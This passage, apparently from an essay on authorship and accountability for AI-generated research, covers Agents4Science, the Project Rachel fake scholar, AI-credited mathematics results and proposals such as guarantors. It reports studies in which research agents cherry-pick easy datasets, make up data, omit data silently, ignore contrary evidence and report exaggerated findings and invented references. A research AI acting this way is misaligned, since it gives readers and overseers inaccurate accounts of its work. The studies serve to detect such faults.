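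The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253. Human experts then read the 79 highest-scoring papers without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude each appeared in a third. About one paper in six used a specialised research agent, and the rest relied on general-purpose models.

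The checklist divided research into four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. For each stage, the human co-authors chose one of four levels, from at least 95% human work to at least 95% AI work. They reported the highest AI level at every stage for 23.3% of all submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement. The evidence is weak because only 48 papers were accepted, so the difference comes to about four papers. The levels are also self-reported, and people who enter a contest for AI-led research have some reason to understate their own part.

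People were more involved in the early stages and left more of the analysis and writing to the AI system. This matters for accountability because a researcher who supplies the idea and delegates the rest may know least about the parts of the paper that readers are most likely to question. In the drug trial, for example, a line of code in the analysis dropped 40 patients, and the written paper falsely stated that everyone was included.

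The organisers also built a program that searched the web for every reference. It found no problem in 111 of the 253 papers and flagged at least one reference in each of the other 142. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but many teams had noticed invented references themselves. One complained that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related" to the subject. Others reported that their models had exaggerated the importance of weak findings.

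The AI reviewers had mixed success. One found that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. But scores depended heavily on which model reviewed the paper: on a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30 and Gemini gave 4.23. Gemini called one submission "technically flawless", while the human expert who read it suspected that the team had not finished the experiments or had reported only the good results.

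When the program flagged a reference, the organisers posted a notice on the paper's public page. The first author, an AI, could not do anything about it, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors have to check references carefully. Human co-authors, listed after the AI, also presented the 14 papers that the organisers chose to highlight. The organisers' own report on the conference has five authors, all human, and includes a note of what each contributed and a statement that all approved the final manuscript.

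Agents4Science was useful as an experiment because everyone knew what it meant for an AI to be listed as first author. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes it as the first venue to require AI authorship, and the system's developers submitted a paper it had produced. Readers who saw a name like GPT-5 in a medical journal's byline would not have the same explanation for it.

### Rachel So

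In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) went further and invented a scholar, Rachel So (an anagram of "e-scholar"), to see how academics and their systems would respond to an AI author.

AI systems generated the papers. At first, a script sent a topic to ScholarQA, a tool that summarises research literature, and turned the answer into a formatted manuscript. Later, an agent running on Claude 4.5 wrote the papers and looked up references in a database. The humans chose Rachel So's name and field, wrote the script and the instructions, and set up a Google Scholar profile. They kept to subjects such as publishing ethics because errors in medicine or the natural sciences could hurt people. Since journals and preprint servers would not accept an AI author, they put the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar found them.

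The first paper appeared on 11 March 2025. Monperrus and colleagues give the total number of papers as "10+" in one place and 13 in another, but list 16 titles. On 16 August the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript. The researchers declined without telling the editor that So was an AI. Ten days after the invitation, a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university cited one of the papers. In November the AI search engine Perplexity ranked another as its top source on journals' policies towards AI-generated content.

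Every paper carried a disclosure that began "Rachel So is an AI scientist" and explained that "she" studies the effect of AI on science. Many readers would take this to mean a woman who works on AI. Monperrus and colleagues admit that the student probably did not know what the thesis was citing. They had considered a plainer name, such as "Rachel AI-Generated", but feared that prejudice against AI would spoil the experiment.

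Rachel So illustrates what editors fear better than Jack Hetherington's cat does. The cat's coauthor, Hetherington, was a physicist who could answer for the whole paper. Someone who found an error in one of Rachel So's papers would first have had to find out who was behind the name. The three researchers put their own names on the report about the project, each with a footnote reading "Human", so readers can ask them about the experiment.

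One proposal is that publishers accept AI authors but distinguish those who can contribute intellectually from those who can bear responsibility, since AI systems cannot accept corrections or bear professional consequences. Project Rachel is better evidence that AI systems cannot bear responsibility than that they can contribute intellectually. It shows that an AI author can acquire a profile, a citation and an invitation without anybody noticing, but one citation in a student thesis is little evidence that the papers were any good.

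### Mathematics in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI agents were producing results that mathematicians wanted for their own sake. Many of these concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is tied to how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least five twelfths of these zeros do. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), dated 10 August and with Claude as the only name in its byline, raised the proven minimum to two thirds.

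A footnote in the paper divides the credit in unusual detail. It credits Claude with the argument and its verification. According to the footnote, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians at Anthropic, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the result and "take responsibility for its communication".

An appendix describes how the proof came about. Sumner asked an unreleased Claude model to resume work on the Riemann hypothesis and urged it to have faith in its abilities. The model replied that confidence was no substitute for a proof. It then started 23 agents on different approaches. One agent, while working on another question, produced an argument that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. The model assigned further agents to look for specific faults in the argument, and another agent raised the figure to two thirds. After ten rounds of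 this, the model concluded that more checking by copies of itself would add nothing and that a human expert needed to check the argument.

Anthropic reports that Furman and Alpöge then examined the work to understand the results and how they related to earlier research. Scientific American, citing the company, reported that humans contributed little more than encouragement to the original search. The mathematician James Maynard praised Anthropic for giving due credit to previous work.

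Sumner's credit is less clear. He appears in the acknowledgements as "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", but he isn't on the byline. He should be if that description is accurate, but if he mainly offered encouragement, it overstates his contribution.

The acknowledgements also state that any remaining errors "are the author's". Human authors often write this to keep blame off colleagues who helped them. Here the listed author is Claude, a program that cannot be embarrassed by errors or send the publisher a correction. In practice a reader who found a mistake would write to Furman or Alpöge, and the paper directs readers to the people it acknowledges for the full transcript of the session.

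In October, Anthropic released a result on 3-SAT, the computer science problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set so that the whole formula is true. For 27 years, many researchers had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

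Hexagon, the online repository that hosts the paper, lists Anthropic as the paper's contributor and names no individual, but a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), describes Claude as the only named author. Listing a company is better than a byline with only Rachel So on it, because a company can receive a letter and withdraw a paper, but readers still can't tell who at Anthropic understands the algorithm.

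Hexagon also labels how each paper was produced. It describes this one as "Primarily AI-generated text" and lists human understanding as "some parts". Few journals give readers this information, which is more useful than a byline for deciding whom to ask about what. If a reader asks about the other parts, Anthropic might have to ask the model. The company's computer-checkable version of the proof does not remove this difficulty. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote that version and other instances of the same models reviewed it.

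On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with a short note instead of a conventional paper. The note has no byline or signature, but he wrote it in the first person, and the "I" is clearly Alpöge.

In it, Alpöge credited himself with steering the work towards a promising approach and Claude with much of what followed. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. He admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. A prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it unreadable. He paraphrased a summary by Claude for parts of the history he did not understand well, and warned that the result might make no sense.

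He also promised to do his best to understand the argument, explain it and write it up. Alpöge could not yet give the reasons for every step, so he was not fully answerable for the proof. But he had publicly committed to working towards full accountability, with his reputation at stake. If Claude had written the same promise and not kept it, nobody would have been entitled to feel let down.

Other mathematicians have divided the credit as he did. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, named his web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. His computer checks, like those of several others, confirmed the proof. The proof was correct from the start, but people were only beginning to be able to explain it. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, written with Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, two days after the announcement, had 265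 pages and reduced the central inequality to 13 statements that it did not yet prove.

Humans can also dispute credit among themselves. In *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, Kakaes reports on OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had found a "singularity" in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The result settled another famous problem, but it started an argument about who deserved credit, because it depended on a long programme of earlier research. Listing an agent as an author would not have resolved the argument, because the earlier researchers would have wanted recognition whoever obtained the final result.

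Sometimes the results that AI systems produce have already been published. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten such problems, but the answers were already in print. An author who takes credit for a known result normally has to apologise, but when an AI system is credited with it, the apology has to come from whoever made the announcement.

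### How well agents report their own research

OpenAI withdrew three of 722 AI-written mathematics papers within a day of releasing them in October 2026, because of an error in a plus or minus sign. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 computer-checked files released with the papers did not state the theorem that the corresponding paper claimed. A computer had accepted the proof in each of those files, but the proof did not match the paper's description of it.

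Such mismatches can arise more easily in experimental science, because no program can certify that a paper describes an experiment correctly. Bianchi and colleagues report that faulty code frustrated several teams at Agents4Science, and that people had to correct other errors.

Some of these teams noticed exaggerated findings, which matter more for authorship than weak results do. A weak result is harmless if it is reported accurately, but a person who signs an inflated report becomes accountable for claims that the experiments do not support.

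Part of the problem may lie in how agents handle evidence during research. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and see the results). Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, required the agent to carry out a known procedure. Others required it to infer an answer from evidence, such as identifying the ions in a simulated chemical sample when it could use up only a limited amount of the sample.

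Ríos-García and colleagues then labelled the steps in the agents' records, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief, and traced how the steps depended on each other. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it proposed a hypothesis but never designed an experiment to test it. The agent revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26% of the records, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%.

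Agents followed much the same pattern in routine procedures and in detective work, although ignoring a result does less harm in a routine procedure. The choice of scaffold made little difference. In the harder areas, agents improved only when they were shown nearly all of a successful run.

This study has two weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, did the labelling, so its mistakes could affect the percentages. However, two human experts who separately annotated records found the same decline in performance on harder kinds of task. The models, especially GPT-4o, are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may ignore evidence less often.

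An agent that ignores an inconvenient result may still write a convincing paper. Luo and colleagues examined how much of this behaviour a reader could detect. They tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, which produced the workshop paper. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on something in its training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

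In one experiment, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets and asked it to choose four on which to test its method. The systems could see the best previous score on each dataset but not how hard it was. They tended to choose datasets with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or took the first few on the list. The four datasets would look respectable in the finished paper, so a reader would have no reason to ask about the other 16.

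To test for cheating in another experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the examples, so that even a system that had found the true rule could expect to score no more than 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that it had looked at the answers. Neither system did this, but both occasionally made up data or used only part of the data they had received without mentioning it in the paper, a fault also found in the drug trial.

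Both systems also chose which experiments to report based partly on the final test scores, even when a method had done badly in earlier checks. If someone tries 20 useless methods on the same test, one will probably look fairly good by luck, and a paper that reports only that one will be wrong even if every number in it is accurate.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether research by these systems contained such faults. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A human expert might do better from the paper alone, but much of the necessary information isn't in it. A scientist who reads an agent's manuscript carefully, finds nothing wrong and signs it may therefore be accountable for an error they had no chance of spotting.

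## Papers for which no one meets the criteria

It is not clear that the ICMJE's criteria even allow a scientist to sign a paper that an agent has produced.

Suppose a cardiologist wants to know whether a blood pressure drug works in people over 75. She gives an AI agent access to the deposited data from twelve old trials and types a one-sentence question. Over the weekend, the agent decides which trials to combine, chooses a statistical method, runs the analysis and drafts a paper. On Monday the cardiologist reads the draft closely, finds nothing to change and approves it. The argument that this paper has no author runs as follows:

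1. An author must meet all four of the ICMJE's criteria.
2. The agent does not meet them, because it cannot be accountable for the work.
3. The cardiologist does not meet them, because she made no substantial contribution to the research.
4. Nobody else meets them.
5. Therefore, the paper has no author.

The agent fails the criteria for the usual reason, which is that it cannot be held accountable for the paper. The fourth premise also holds. The engineers who built the agent and the doctors who ran the twelve trials all helped make the paper possible, but none of them has seen it, so none has approved it.

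The premise about the cardiologist is the weakest. She has approved the final version, agreed to be accountable, and probably met the criterion on drafting, since the ICMJE now accepts critical review of a draft. She could do all of that on Monday morning, after the research was over. Only a contribution to the research itself has to come earlier. She might reply that she asked the question, and that conceiving a study counts as a contribution.

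Whether asking the question counts here depends on how one reads "substantial", which the criteria leave vague. If she had noticed that her older patients kept fainting on the drug, guessed why and asked the agent to test her guess, most colleagues would call her contribution substantial. But she asked whether the drug works in people over 75, which any doctor could have asked.

If the cardiologist does fall short, she would be responsible for a paper that she is not allowed to put her name to. COPE makes the humans involved fully responsible for the whole manuscript, and *AI and authorship*, a policy from September 2026, makes human authors "solely accountable" for everything they submit, including what an AI system generated. Her case differs from the radically collaborative research that Levy discusses, where many people did the work but nobody can answer for all of it, because she is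 willing to answer for the paper but did almost none of the work.

Editors know about the problem but have not solved it. At the statistics editors' panel in August 2026, an audience member asked who should get credit when a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a co-author. According to *Generative AI in Publishing*, the panel supported detailed disclosure of contributions but did not settle who gets credit or who is liable when the human contribution is small.

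### How much autonomy it takes

Resnik and colleagues divide the use of AI in research into four stages. The last column of this table adds what each stage means for a person who wants to be an author.

| Stage | Role of AI | Can a person meet the contribution criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers do not use AI | Yes |
| 1 | A tool without autonomy, under human supervision and control | Yes |
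| 2 | An assistant with a significant degree of autonomy, still under human supervision and control | It depends on what the person did |
| 3 | A fully autonomous researcher, without substantial human supervision or control | Probably not |

They place today's agents at stage 2. They think some systems could probably work at close to stage 3 if people let them, though with significant limitations. Papers without eligible authors might therefore seem to be a future problem.

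But the problem already arises at stage 2. Resnik and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined scientist who assigns a project to a "chief" AI agent. Within two weeks, the agent directs other agents and robots, hires a few people for jobs the robots cannot do, analyses the data and writes a draft. The scientist makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it. Resnik and colleagues later use this scientist to illustrate the problem of papers with no eligible author.

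The scientist could have stopped the agent on any day of those two weeks, which gave them control of the project in one sense but was not a contribution to it. The stages describe who is in charge, whereas the ICMJE's contribution criterion concerns who did the research. A scientist who wrote a detailed protocol and went on holiday while the agent followed it would have contributed more than one who only watched the agent all day, despite supervising it less.

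### Asking people to do more

Some people would list the agent as the author and thank the human in the acknowledgements. Resnik and colleagues reject this because the agent still could not take responsibility. They also reject the complaint that an agent left off the byline is a "ghost author", since that term assumes that the agent has the rights and duties of a person. They think journals and institutions should prevent papers like this by requiring people to be substantially involved from the beginning and at important decisions, so that somebody meets the criteria by the end.

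This would work well for the cardiologist, who could have used her medical judgement to decide which trials were similar enough to combine. That might have improved the paper. Resnik and colleagues recommend treating an agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They accept that this takes time and may seem to defeat the purpose of an autonomous system, but they do not want to sacrifice accountability and rigour for efficiency. They also concede that some kinds of work, such as molecular screening and carbon dating, may one day be highly automated.

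Their solution is less helpful once an agent has made a discovery, because nobody can go back and take part in it. If the discovery is correct and important, it would be foolish to keep it out of the literature because no human helped. For such cases, Resnik and colleagues suggest adding human work afterwards, which they call "less than ideal". Someone could audit the data or the analysis, propose another interpretation, or reproduce an experiment.

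Auditing a study after it is finished may prepare someone to answer questions about it better than contributing early would, although an early contribution is more likely to improve the design. Suppose a statistician who had no part in a cardiologist's study downloads the data, repeats the analysis with his own code and gets the same answer. He has analysed data for the work, which the ICMJE recognises as a contribution. He can also explain the result to a reader two years later, which somebody who only suggested the topic could not do.

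People may add work only to qualify for authorship. A cardiologist who asks the agent for one more graph and writes a paragraph about it makes the paper longer but no more reliable. An editor who sees only the finished manuscript would have trouble telling her contribution from the statistician's.

### The senior author who writes nothing

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two professors to argue that the person who directs an AI system may already have contributed enough to qualify as an author.

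Professor Smith has an idea for a paper. She gives her postdoc, Charlie, the thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative references, and asks him for a draft. She reads it carefully and suggests improvements, which he makes. She then checks the argument and the references again and adds her name as senior author, without having written any of the text. Professor Jones does the same, but with a language model instead of a postdoc. She submits the paper as its only author and discloses what the model did.

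Hurshman and colleagues argue that Smith is an author because she contributed to the conception of the work, reviewed the draft critically, approved it and accepted accountability, and that Jones is an author too because she did the same things. They do not claim that researchers should work as Jones does. A postdoc, unlike a language model, learns from writing a draft for a professor, and universities may have good reason to protect such jobs. But these would be reasons to discourage Jones's way of working, not to deny that she is an author.

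Hurshman and colleagues consider the objection that Smith isn't an author either, because authors write. They reply that "author" has a technical meaning in research. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination had more than 15,000 co-authors, most of whom cannot have written any of it, and requiring every author to write some of the text would have hidden the work of thousands of people who collected data. They accept that poetry and law may need stricter rules, but argue that science must either recognise Jones as an author or revise the criteria and take authorship away from many senior researchers who now have it.

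Another objection is that a text a machine produces expresses nobody's intention, so it has no author. Hurshman and colleagues answer that Jones can supply the intention by reading the draft and endorsing it as what she wants to say. This seems right for a scientific paper. Similarly, a minister who delivers a speech that an aide wrote has still made the promises in it.

The two cases do differ afterwards. If a reader questions a paragraph in Smith's paper, she can ask Charlie why he wrote it, and he is accountable for it along with her. Jones has no one to question or share accountability with. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that she may have to vouch for every part of the paper, including what the model produced, and so has more checking to do than Smith. They add that if she does this properly, her contribution may in some sense be more authorial than Smith's.

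The argument does not make the cardiologist an author. Jones supplied the thesis, the structure and some of the references, and she sent the draft back with criticisms. The cardiologist supplied only a question and her approval. If Smith had contributed only that much, Smith would be a professor who tells a postdoc to look into something and signs whatever comes back, which many scientists would call gift authorship. The comparison therefore helps to distinguish authors from non-authors, but a person whose agent comes up with its own thesis does not qualify as an author.

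It also raises a question of fairness between humans. Smith appears as the last of two authors, while Jones, who did the same amount of work, appears as the sole author. A hiring committee that counts sole-authored papers will prefer Jones. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a practical reason to give the model the byline position a human would have had, though they don't commit to that policy. A statement of who did what would correct the impression just as well, if committees read it.

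### Breaking authorship into parts

The argument that the cardiologist's paper has no author depends on requiring one person to meet all four criteria. Brian Earp, one of the four philosophers who compared Smith and Jones, wrote *Authorship schmauthorship* (2026) with Guernon and Porsdam Mann. They argue for dividing authorship into parts, so that a paper could name one person for the idea and another for the checking without claiming that anyone did everything.

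Earp and colleagues invited the bioethics editor Udo Schuklenk, among others, to comment on authorship and generative AI. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, he summarises their argument that generative AI will force us to break authorship into its component parts, and that different kinds of output may need different criteria. He accepts that they may be right, but calls papers without authors a "pseudo-problem" because a journal only needs a named human who will vouch for what it prints.

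Earp (2026) tried a modest version himself with *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, a blog post that Claude Opus 4.6 mainly produced, with minimal prompting and editing from him. His name is in the byline, but according to a note at the top, it stands for "something like editorship", or perhaps for "schmauthorship". The post argues that much criticism of AI is itself careless writing. A reader who disagrees knows that Earp chose to publish this argument but did not compose it. An ordinary byline would have conveyed only that he chose to publish it.

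*Owning what one did not make*, an article from October 2026, explains why the label matters. The same work can give someone a good claim to have edited something but not to be its sole creator. This is part of the cardiologist's difficulty. She did real work, but "author" is the wrong word for it, and a medical journal has no other byline role to offer her.

In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, Ryan (2026) thinks that a scholar who submits an AI-generated text as its author makes a false or at least very misleading claim, even if she discloses where the text came from, because she did not do the research. He proposes a new category of article, the Research-Discovery Report, whose author claims only to report what an AI system found. She would submit her prompts and other records, describe her method, check the references and whatever else is easy to check, and respond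 to the reviewers.

Ryan expects some scholars to become skilled at getting good research out of AI systems, and thinks they will deserve credit for it. His proposal would suit the cardiologist, who could truthfully say that she had found something out by asking an agent. Its weakness is that it depends on how thoroughly the reporter checks the work. A reporter who had checked only the references would have missed the error in the drug trial, so readers would need to know how much had been checked.

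Some philosophers accept that works can exist without authors. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites Irmak and Nawar, who describe the output of generative AI this way, and Moruzzi thinks some of that output leaves genuine "authorship gaps" in copyright. A gap in copyright may do little harm, since it means nobody owns the text. A scientific paper without an author is more of a problem, because readers still need someone to contact.

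Splitting authorship does not by itself provide that person. Many journals already use CRediT, a standard list of fourteen roles, to state what each author did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that CRediT names kinds of contribution but does not settle who is responsible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes a similar point about disclosure, which can show that an AI system was involved but not who understands, endorses and answers for the resulting judgements. If the cardiologist's paper listed the agent for analysis and her for "supervision", a reader who doubted the analysis would still not know whether she could defend it. One of the parts therefore has to be answering for the work, and somebody has to accept it.

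### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be given that job. In 2004 Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap. People had traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it did. Matthias argued that neither can predict what a machine that keeps learning will do, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Society must then do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

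The argument rests on two common conditions for moral responsibility, that a person had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it. Suppose the agent left out every patient whose weight was missing from the records, and these were mostly the sickest patients, whom nurses could not get onto the scales. The cardiologist read the draft closely and checked a sample of the agent's code, but not the line that excluded them. She didn't choose to exclude those patients, and she had no particular reason to suspect that the agent had. The agent isn't a moral agent. If the paper then misleads doctors, perhaps nobody is to blame.

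Resnik and colleagues would hold the cardiologist responsible. They admit that this may seem drastic, since we do not usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But they think it would be morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible when an agent fabricates data. This explains why we would like somebody to be responsible, but it does not show that the cardiologist did anything wrong. The comparison with the student is not reassuring either, because a university can discipline a student but not an agent.

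Their argument is stronger for someone who uses AI to conduct research and never reviews the output. They consider this reckless, which is enough for a finding of misconduct under the US rules. That would cover a researcher who submits an agent's draft unread. They concede that such a charge would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence. The cardiologist, who read the draft and checked a sample of the code, was probably not reckless, and some would say she was not negligent either.

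In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener denies that there is a gap. He starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents may demand that he explain what happened and how he tried to prevent it, and he owes them a reply. Kiener calls this duty strict moral answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation.

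Most philosophers would not call this a form of moral responsibility. Shoemaker, for example, says that the driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Kiener replies that when we fail to achieve what an obligation was for, we still owe something. A parent who has to cancel a promised trip to the beach, even for a good reason, should take the children another day or at least apologise. For the driver, the next best thing to not hitting the child is to answer to the parents. Kiener does not regard this argument as conclusive, but it explains why the shrug would be so offensive.

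The cardiologist meets both of his conditions. She helped cause the harm by publishing the paper, and anyone who publishes medical research has an obligation to guard against misleading doctors. So she must answer for the missing patients even if she was as careful as anyone could expect.

Others may have to answer as well. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among those who play a part when a self-driving vehicle kills someone. An agent's paper similarly involves the company that trained the model, the people who built the software around it, and perhaps the university that bought it. Kiener concludes that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little, and that the difficulty is handling the excess. If an editor questioned the paper, the developer could well blame the user for not checking it, while the user blamed the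 developer for not testing the system.

Journals can deal with this abundance more easily than the police can after a road accident. A journal can refuse to publish until one person has agreed to take questions and handle corrections. That person need not be the most blameworthy, or blameworthy at all. A responsibility gap in Matthias's sense is mainly a gap in blame, and honest mistakes by human researchers leave the same gap. The gap doesn't stop anyone from agreeing in advance to be accountable.

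But Kiener stresses that answering does not require a detailed or sophisticated report of what happened. If the driver was plainly not at fault, he may only need to say that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. That answer would not satisfy an editor. The cardiologist may owe an answer in Kiener's sense and still be unable to explain why the patients with no recorded weight are missing, and then someone else has to go through the agent's code.

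### Full blame and partial credit

Taking on this job may leave a person worse off. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that generative AI creates an imbalance between credit and blame. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) explains why. People decide to publish, so they bear full responsibility for a bad result, but the public and institutions tend to give the system some of the credit for a good one. Without a clear standard for authorship, people who use AI will end up "losing on both sides".

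The imbalance between blame and credit is sometimes fair. A restaurant owner is to blame for serving bad oysters, though she gets little credit for how good oysters taste. Similarly, someone can deserve blame for a bad paper because of one careless decision to submit it, but earning credit for a good one normally takes months of work. If the cardiologist spent an hour on the study, it is reasonable for her to get an hour's worth of credit and still have to correct the errors.

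Cases are harder when the person did more than observers can see. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ask in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* whether it makes a difference if someone has fine-tuned the system on their own earlier work, written without AI. A historian who trains a model on thirty years of her own essays has put a lot into what it writes, even if her latest prompt was one line long. She seems to deserve more credit than a stranger who types the same line into an ordinary chatbot. But the contribution criterion concerns contributions to the paper in question, and her essays may have contributed only its style.

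Fair or not, the imbalance affects what people tell journals. A researcher who admits that an agent did nearly everything may lose the credit, keep the blame and, under the ICMJE's criteria, lose her place on the byline. One who exaggerates her part keeps all the credit, with about the same risk of blame. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, written by editors, raises the same worry that people will claim authorship of papers to which they contributed too little. Journals that apply the criteria strictly but can't check how a study was done turn away candid researchers and let through those who exaggerate. An honest category such as Ryan's would at least give researchers less reason to lie.

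### When nobody can find the operator

So far somebody has always been willing to come forward. Even if the cardiologist is a poor candidate for authorship, an editor can write to her. But an agent can also submit a manuscript to a journal under an invented name or someone else's.

*AICID* (2026) cites a case, documented by Spinellis in 2025, in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without the researcher's knowledge. A reader with a question about the article would have written to someone who had never seen it. The researcher could truthfully disown the article, and had no records to trace and no reason to bear the consequences. Rachel So's papers were less troubling in this respect, because three researchers were behind her and later acknowledged it.

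In Kiener's view, whoever set the agent to work is still answerable for the article, but that is little help to a reader who cannot find that person. Naming the agent on the byline would not help either, because its name would not lead the reader to its operator.

*AICID* argues that a submission from an AI author looks identical to one from a human, so only a manual investigation can tell them apart. It proposes identifiers for AI authors, with a structured link to the human operator who deployed the system. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a number, like the ORCID numbers that distinguish researchers with similar names, but their aim is to see whether a particular agent keeps making the same kind of error. They compare the number to the serial number on an electron microscope.

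Either scheme would help with operators who are willing to be found. Someone who puts a stranger's name on a paper is unlikely to register the agent that wrote it, so a journal would also have to confirm that the people on a byline exist and have agreed to be listed. A journal that receives a manuscript from an agent and cannot trace anyone behind it has good reason to reject it, because the journal could not tell, for example, whether the patients in a trial existed.

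### Scarcer authors

As agents become more autonomous, fewer people will meet all four criteria for the papers they submit. Researchers already seem to be handing a good deal of their work to AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in a sample from the first 20 days of August. It also reports that the long decline of single-author papers stopped or reversed around 2022 in 23 of 26 fields, most strongly in those where a model can take over writing, coding and statistics. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so AI may not be the whole explanation.

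If models are replacing colleagues, fewer people will be left to ask about a paper. In the original drug trial, the clinician could not explain the missing patients, but the statistician could find out what had happened to them. If an agent had done the statistics, the clinician might have been the only person left to reply to the editor. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a related problem, that authors can now produce polished-looking manuscripts with little effort and without understanding or verifying their contents.

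The accountability criterion still holds. The cardiologist can promise to make sure questions about her paper are answered, and she can keep that promise by hiring a statistician to go through the agent's code. The promise will be harder to keep than when her colleagues did the work, and a careless person may make it without knowing what it involves. But that is a reason to ask more of the people who make it, and an agent that did everything else still could not make it for them.

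When an AI agent works autonomously, it is hard for any person to meet the contribution criterion, even one who is willing to meet the accountability criterion. Requiring the same person to meet both works well when people do the research, but when an agent has done it, this rule excludes the only person offering to answer for the paper. Editors can insist that people do more of the research, as Resnik and colleagues recommend, and this will often produce better papers. For results that an agent has already found by itself, editors will have to accept a thorough audit as a contribution or let someone answer for a paper without claiming to be its author.

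## Human guarantors and sponsors

The idea that someone could answer for a paper without being its author predates chatbots. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed replacing authors with contributors, who had done some of the work, and guarantors, who took responsibility for the integrity of the whole. Habgood-Coote explains that biomedical journals adopted a milder version, which kept the byline and the ICMJE's criteria but added a statement of contributions and the name of a guarantor at the end of the paper. This version does not help the cardiologist whose agent did the research, because she still has to qualify for the byline.

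### Four roles in place of authorship

Habgood-Coote would abolish the byline and list people under four roles:

- A contributor put practical or intellectual labour into the project and deserves some of the credit.
- A writer helped to write the paper.
- A spokesperson coordinates replies to criticism and decisions about retraction.
- A guarantor gives their word that all the claims in the paper are true.

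One person can have several roles. Habgood-Coote's own paper lists him as its only writer, spokesperson and guarantor. It also lists 40 other contributors, whom most philosophers would have thanked in the acknowledgements instead.

The guarantor and the spokesperson correspond to the two readings of the ICMJE's fourth criterion. A guarantor vouches for the paper, while a spokesperson makes sure questions about it are answered. In the drug trial that left out 40 patients, the clinician could have been a contributor and the spokesperson without vouching for a table she could not check. The head of the group could have been the guarantor, and so accountable for the false table. Whoever caused the error would also have been accountable, because Habgood-Coote holds contributors accountable for their own parts.

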